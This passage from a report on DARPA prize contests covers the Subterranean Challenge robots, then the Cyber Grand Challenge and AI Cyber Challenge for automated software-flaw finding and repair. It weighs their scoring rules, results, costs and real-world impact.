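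The ranking depended heavily on a single run. A different team had won each of the earlier rounds, and CoSTAR, led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, found 11 of 20 objects in a 30-minute practice run just before the final. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) reports that the locomotion systems of CoSTAR's robots failed in the final. The organisers' 2023 retrospective also compared the teams by the coverage and accuracy of their maps, which may matter more to a rescuer than the number of objects found.

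Even the winners struggled with some of the problems of 2015. One CERBERUS robot sent its supervisor 30 reports of carbon dioxide in five minutes, because the team had set the detection threshold too low. He scored nothing for 18 minutes, partly because he had to check these reports. The team's drone flew up into the roof of the starting area, and a safety pilot had to land it. In their retrospective, the organisers called the supervisor both essential and the weak link, much as Atkeson and colleagues had said of operators. But by 2021 one person could run several robots at once, and the robots did much of the exploring on their own.

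### Funded and self-funded teams

DARPA spent $82.3 million on the Subterranean Challenge, including $7.45 million (about 9 per cent) in prizes. It awarded $5 million of the prize money in the final and the rest in the preliminary rounds.

Funded teams outscored self-funded teams with physical robots. Based on the scores in Robohub's *Exploring the DARPA SubTerranean Challenge* (2020), funded teams averaged 8.4 points in the tunnel round and 9.4 in the urban round, while self-funded teams averaged 3.5 and 3.8. In the final, the six funded teams averaged almost 17 points and the two self-funded teams scored 2 each. Every funded finalist brought at least one legged robot, according to *ArtPlanner* (2023), although DARPA did not require it.

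As in 2007, DARPA had mostly funded teams that already looked promising, so the gap overstates what its money achieved. The Czech and Canadian team CTU-CRAS-NORLAB is a useful test because its funding changed. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments CTU-CRAS-NORLAB* (Rouček, Pecka and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team came third in both preliminary rounds without DARPA money, ahead of most funded teams. DARPA then funded it for the final, and the team bought better hardware, according to *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022). It finished sixth. One result on a new course does not show that the money was wasted, but it gives no sign that a lack of funding had kept the team behind the leaders.

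Self-funded teams did much better in a parallel virtual contest, in which they wrote software for simulated robots assembled from parts that DARPA supplied. They won three of its four rounds, including the final, where Dynamo, a team based in Spain, took $750,000. Coordinated Robotics scored nothing with its physical robots in the tunnel round but won the virtual one with 50 points, more than twice the runner-up's score. For the physical urban round, it had only four months to prepare and mostly drove its robots by remote control. The cost of building and testing machines seems to have held self-funded teams back more than a lack of ideas.

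According to DARPA's *SubT*, only self-funded teams could win prizes in the preliminary rounds. In the virtual urban round, the funded team BARCS scored 150 points and received no prize, while Coordinated Robotics won $250,000 with 115. CTU-CRAS-NORLAB won $700,000 in the two physical rounds. Like seed funding, these early prizes can support a team for the next stage, but the team earns them with results instead of a proposal.

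Open entry also brought unusual approaches. A self-funded team from Taiwan flew blimps, which could bounce harmlessly off walls and stay in the air longer than drones. But the blimps were too big for narrow passages and drifted in the tunnel's air currents.

### After the contests

The best-documented spillover from the Subterranean Challenge is shared software. Communications of the ACM reported that DARPA released 252 simulated models and 11 virtual cave courses as open source. Timothy Chung, who managed the programme, said teams had contributed to dozens of public software repositories and that others were already using some of the code, including a tool for brightening dark images.

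The contest's influence on the robots themselves is harder to establish. The organisers found that the most successful teams combined different kinds of robots built on reliable commercial products. *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* (2024) links this variety partly to the growing range of robots on the market. The teams therefore benefited from an industry that was already developing, and they tested its products under very demanding conditions.

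Chung thought the contest was worth the money because it had shown how to make robots more reliable and better able to handle surprises, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA SubT Challenge*. CoSTAR's breakdown shows that the robots still needed much improvement. Kottege and colleagues wrote in 2023 that fully autonomous robots were still uncommon in real fieldwork, especially in unknown and dangerous places.

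In 2026, researchers from Team Explorer were still improving the navigation software they had used in the contest. Their paper, *SUPER ODOMETRY 2.0* (2026), describes reliable operation in large underground spaces as an open challenge, mainly because robots can carry only limited computing power and memory. Humanoid robots could sprint and box by then, but according to an October 2026 article on Robohub, none could reliably do a full load of laundry.

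## The Cyber Grand Challenge and the AI Cyber Challenge

In October 2013, a year after it launched the Robotics Challenge, DARPA announced the Cyber Grand Challenge. Each team had to build a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds and repairs security flaws in other software without human help. Specialists still found most flaws by hand, and DARPA (2016) cited estimates that flaws lasted ten months on average before anyone found and repaired them. More than 100 teams registered.

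### A contest on artificial programs

The organisers gave each system unfamiliar programs in machine code, without the source code that programmers write. Every program had at least one hidden flaw. A system could show it had found one by producing an input that made the program crash or leak data. It also had to supply a repaired version that still worked and ran at close to the original speed.

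The programs ran on DECREE, a simplified operating system made for the contest. An ordinary operating system offers programs hundreds of built-in services. According to Trail of Bits' *Your tool works better than mine?* (2016), DECREE offered only seven, and its programs could not share memory or run several tasks at once. These limits made the problem small enough to attempt.

In the qualifying round of June 2015, the systems had 24 hours to find and fix flaws in 131 programs. Trail of Bits, a New York security firm, reported in *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) that its system found flaws in 65 of them and rewrote 94. The firm came ninth, but only seven teams advanced. DARPA paid four of the seven $750,000 each, probably because it already funded the other three by contract.

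In the final, held in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, the systems defended their own copies of 82 programs and attacked their rivals' copies. The contest ran for 96 rounds over about nine hours. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, describe the scoring rule they designed. In each round, a system's score for a program was

score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if the program slowed down or lost functions. Security was 2 if no rival broke the program during the round and 1 if any did. Evaluation ranged from 1 to 2 and rose with the share of rivals whose copies of the program the system broke. Installing a repaired program took it out of service for one round, and it scored zero for that round.

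This last rule made repair risky. Suppose a program has *n* rounds left, rivals would break it in a share *q* of them, and a repair would stop every attack without slowing the program. Leaving aside points for attacking, an untouched program earns (2 − *q*)*n* on average and a repaired one earns 2(*n* − 1). Repair therefore raises the score only if *qn* > 2, that is, if rivals would otherwise break the program in more than two of the remaining rounds. Rivals broke only 20 of the 82 programs during the whole final, so repairing any of the other 62 lost points.

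The winner was Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, a company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers. It ranked sixth of seven at both defence and attack but first at availability, according to the University of Virginia's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. The university helped build the runner-up, Xandra, so it had a reason to point this out. But Computerworld also reported that Mayhem won despite being out of action for most of the last 30 rounds. ForAllSecure received $2 million, Xandra's team $1 million, and Shellphish, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, $750,000.

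Mayhem then played against 14 human teams in the annual hacking contest at DEF CON, a security conference. Mayhem finished last with 72,047 points, less than 2 per cent behind the team above it, while the winners scored 113,555. Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016), which ran the event, said Mayhem had pulled ahead of human teams many times. DARPA's programme manager, Mike Walker, had predicted that it would come last.

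David Brumley led ForAllSecure and mentored the winning human team. In *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018), he recalls that Mayhem exploited a line of code that his human team had suspected but could not break. He thought people were still better at deciding where to look and at inventing new kinds of attack.

### Whether the results carried over to real software

The Cyber Grand Challenge cost $57.1 million, of which $6.75 million, or 12 per cent, was prize money. Critics could object that this money bought success on artificial programs, and Price and colleagues' own account supports that objection. Some programs were so small that using one more page of memory could reduce the availability score to zero, so the organisers padded them with irrelevant data and calculations. Teams could remove this padding and use the savings, which real software does not offer,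 for general protective measures that hide flaws without correcting them.

The criticism applies less to finding flaws than to repairing them. The test programs included simulators of computer processors and were "far from trivial", according to Intel's *Simics Software Automates Cyber Grand Challenge Validation*. Mayhem had also worked on real software before the contest. ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* describes how Carnegie Mellon researchers used it to report 1,200 crashes in Debian, a widely used version of Linux. Brumley describes a study that found 13,875 new bugs in 37,391 Debian programs, at a computing cost of 28 cents per bug.

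The contest deserves only part of the credit for Mayhem, which drew on more than a decade of university research. But Brumley says the contest changed his team's approach. The researchers had favoured symbolic execution, which uses mathematics to work out the inputs that would lead a program down each path. They found that it worked better combined with fuzzing, which runs a program on altered inputs until one causes a crash. Fuzzing eventually exposed 67 per cent of the bugs, often after symbolic execution had reached a promising part of the code.

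ForAllSecure was largely self-funded and planned to use its prize to keep operating, according to Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*. The company later adapted Mayhem to ordinary software. Systems that do everything from finding a flaw to producing a tested repair spread more slowly, and Chin, Kim and colleagues still described them as uncommon in *OSS-CRS* in March 2026.

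### Real code and a duty to publish

DARPA returned to the problem in 2023 with the AI Cyber Challenge. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which wanted to protect hospitals from cyberattacks, joined it in 2024. Teams could now use large language models, which could by then read and write code. Of the 42 teams that entered, seven reached the final, and several of them had links to the earlier contest. Shellphish qualified again, as did Trail of Bits, which had missed the 2016 final. Tyler Nighswander, who had been on the winning team in 2016, competed for the security firm Theori, as he said on the podcast episode DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025).

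This time the organisers used real open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. The semi-final in August 2024 included the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. The final in August 2025 drew on 24 projects, the largest with 4.9 million lines of code. The organisers planted new flaws modelled on old ones, so that a language model could not simply reproduce an answer from its training data. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) systematically studied the final using the competition's database and the teams' code. The authors include organisers and members of competing teams, among them the winning team's leader.

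The new scoring favoured repairs. A repair earned up to 6 points and a proof that a flaw existed up to 2, and both lost half their value by the deadline. The organisers tested each repair against the proofs from every team, so a system could not pass by blocking only the attack it knew about. They also multiplied the score for each task by

1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

where *r* is the share of a team's submissions that were accurate. With half its submissions wrong, a team lost only about 6 per cent of its points. Even this mild penalty decided second place. Theori had the higher score before penalties, but it lost 16.3 points for inaccuracy and finished 8.7 behind Trail of Bits, which cost it $1.5 million in prize money.

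To accept a prize or compete in the final, teams also had to agree to publish their systems as open-source software. This benefited the public directly, but it reduced the commercial value a team could expect (*M* in the entrant's formula), because competitors could copy its work. A sponsor that lowers *M* may have to raise the prize, *V*, and DARPA offered far more cash than in its earlier contests. It paid $2 million to each of the seven semi-final winners, then $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million to the top three in the final. All seven systems were public within weeks of the final.

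The semi-final prizes served much the same purpose as seed funding, as did the preliminary prizes in the Subterranean Challenge. They made up $14 million of the $22.5 million paid in the two rounds, and teams used the money to develop their systems over the following year, according to Trail of Bits (2025). DARPA (2024) put the total prize money at $29.5 million. The other $7 million probably went to entrants on a separate track for small businesses.

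To help the finalists develop their systems, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credit for their AI models, or $50,000 per team.

The contest's total cost is unknown. DARPA's released spending records list it at $4.7 million, which cannot be the total because the semi-final prizes alone cost three times as much. Some of the money came from ARPA-H, and the $4.7 million may cover only part of DARPA's share.

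### The 2025 final

The seven systems ran for 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

| Team | Score | Final prize | Spent on running the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $4 million | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $3 million | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | $1.5 million | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | None | $75,400 |
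| Shellphish | 135.9 | None | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | None | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | None | $7,800 |

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two South Korean universities, won mainly because its system kept running. Trail of Bits' system stopped after the third of seven phases and Theori's after the fourth. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary fuzzing could expose 34 of the 63 planted flaws under laboratory conditions. They concluded that a system that applied basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three, so the ranking is a poor guide to which team had the best ideas. Yet the systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing alone missed, and the researchers attribute most of that gain to language models.

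Together the teams found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, but DARPA has published conflicting percentages. At the award ceremony, Carney put the number planted at 70, which made the results 77 and 61 per cent (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*), and the podcast also used 70. The organisers later corrected the number to 63, which Zhang and colleagues confirm, so the teams found 86 per cent and repaired 68 per cent. The corrected version of DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) still wrongly gives the 68 per cent as a share "of the vulnerabilities identified". The teams repaired 43 of the 54 flaws they found, or 80 per cent.

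Teams improved more at finding flaws than at repairing them. In the semi-final, they found 22 of 59 planted flaws and repaired 15. By the final, the share they found had more than doubled, from 37 to 86 per cent, while the share of found flaws that they repaired had risen only from 68 to 80 per cent.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA reported 18 real flaws and 11 repairs in August 2025. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws and 12 repairs. Woeste's *Hack to the Future*, a follow-up for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), reported that engineers had reproduced 27 issues, not all of them security problems. One project, for instance, warns its users to expect the kind of error some systems reported. Another issue was already known but unfixed.

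DARPA also advertised a cost of about $152 per successful task, which covers only the final's $359,000 in computing and model fees, not the prizes or two years of development. A "task" could be a proof, a repair, a verdict on somebody else's bug report or a correct grouping of these. At $152 each, $359,000 would pay for about 2,400 successes, more than seven teams could have achieved on so few flaws without repeating themselves. Dividing the $359,000 by the 43 planted flaws that at least one team repaired gives about $8,300 per flaw. The rewards that companies pay outside researchers for reporting flaws, which DARPA used as a comparison, also have to cover the researchers' training and unsuccessful searches, so neither figure is comparable with them.

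### What happened to the systems

The published code was hard to use. Chin and colleagues examined all seven systems and found them "largely unusable outside their original teams" more than half a year after the contest. The teams had built them for cloud services that the organisers shut down after the final. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines. Each system's parts also depended so heavily on one another that a researcher could not easily combine one team's bug-finder with another's repair tool.

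The paper introduced a framework for solving these problems, so its authors, several from Team Atlanta, had some reason to emphasize the problems. Trail of Bits had already released a version of its system that runs on a laptop. But the framework does work. The authors moved part of Team Atlanta's system onto it and found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects.

DARPA and ARPA-H set aside $1.4 million for teams that used their systems on important real-world software, up to $200,000 per team. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000. The unspent 41 per cent suggests that putting the systems to use required more than a modest cash incentive.

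Woeste gives figures for repairs accepted by the maintainers who look after each project. The Fuzzing Brain team, which finished fourth in the final, had found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and maintainers had confirmed 43 and fixed 36. Team Atlanta, the winner, had found 25 flaws in 16 projects, and nine of those flaws had been fixed. Fuzzing Brain apparently did more for real projects in this period than Team Atlanta. Together, the two teams reported 87 flaws, of which 45 were fixed, though some of the fixes may be the maintainers' own work.

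Operators of critical infrastructure, whom the contest was mainly meant to help, have been slower to take part. Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that Theori had agreements with fewer than five operators, and that some did not see the need or could not get permission. Trail of Bits has had more success working with the US health department to find flaws in medical devices, but it had to build an entirely new system to do this. Theori now sells a version of its system, so the system still has some commercial value despite the duty to publish it.

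### How much credit the contest deserves

By May 2026, general-purpose AI models were also finding many serious software flaws. Anthropic had announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too dangerous to release to the public. This makes it harder to judge what would have happened without the challenge than it was for driverless cars, where the industry took years to develop after the last race.

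Nobody can tell how much of the teams' progress between the semi-final and the final came from their own work either, because the organisers entered no baseline system. Commercial language models improved during that year, and the organisers also changed the tasks and let teams run their systems more freely. Zhang and colleagues recommend including baselines in future contests.

The reviewers did run a partial control, in which they gave Claude Code, a general-purpose coding assistant, a proof of each planted flaw and asked it to write a repair. Using a model from February 2025, it correctly repaired 33 of the 63 flaws for about $120 in model fees, compared with 43 for the seven contest systems combined. Its task was easier, because it did not have to find the flaws or work unattended for six days. But the reviewers also checked its repairs by hand and rejected 20 that had passed the automatic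 tests, whereas the contest relied on automatic tests for its scores. A cheap general tool was therefore fairly close to the specialised systems on simple repairs, and models have improved greatly since.

The contest deserves more credit for its emphasis on repair. Kilian and Ingram (2026) wrote in *From Finding to Fixing*, when Google turned to automated repairs that July, that finding more flaws adds to maintainers' work unless someone also fixes them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already stopped paying for bug reports because unconfirmed AI-written ones overwhelmed them. Before the shortage of repairs became so obvious, DARPA had made a repair worth three times as much as a proof of a flaw and had required systems to test their repairs. DARPA judged well what the field would need, but there is no evidence that the contest led Google or other companies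 to work on repair.

The contest also changed some specialists' minds about AI. Kathleen Fisher, who directed the DARPA office responsible for it, said on the podcast that many competitors were sceptical at the start and expected traditional analysis tools to win. They would probably have changed their minds by 2026 anyway, but the contest gave them two years of practice first.

Finalists told Cybersecurity Dive that their systems remain much cheaper to run than the large AI companies' products. They have an interest in saying so, and their systems depend on those companies' models. Better models should improve the contest's systems too, but also make it easier for others to build rivals. AI companies had strong commercial reasons to make their models better at coding, so AI would probably have improved at finding flaws about as quickly without DARPA. The contest more plausibly brought forward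 the work of testing repairs and getting them to maintainers.
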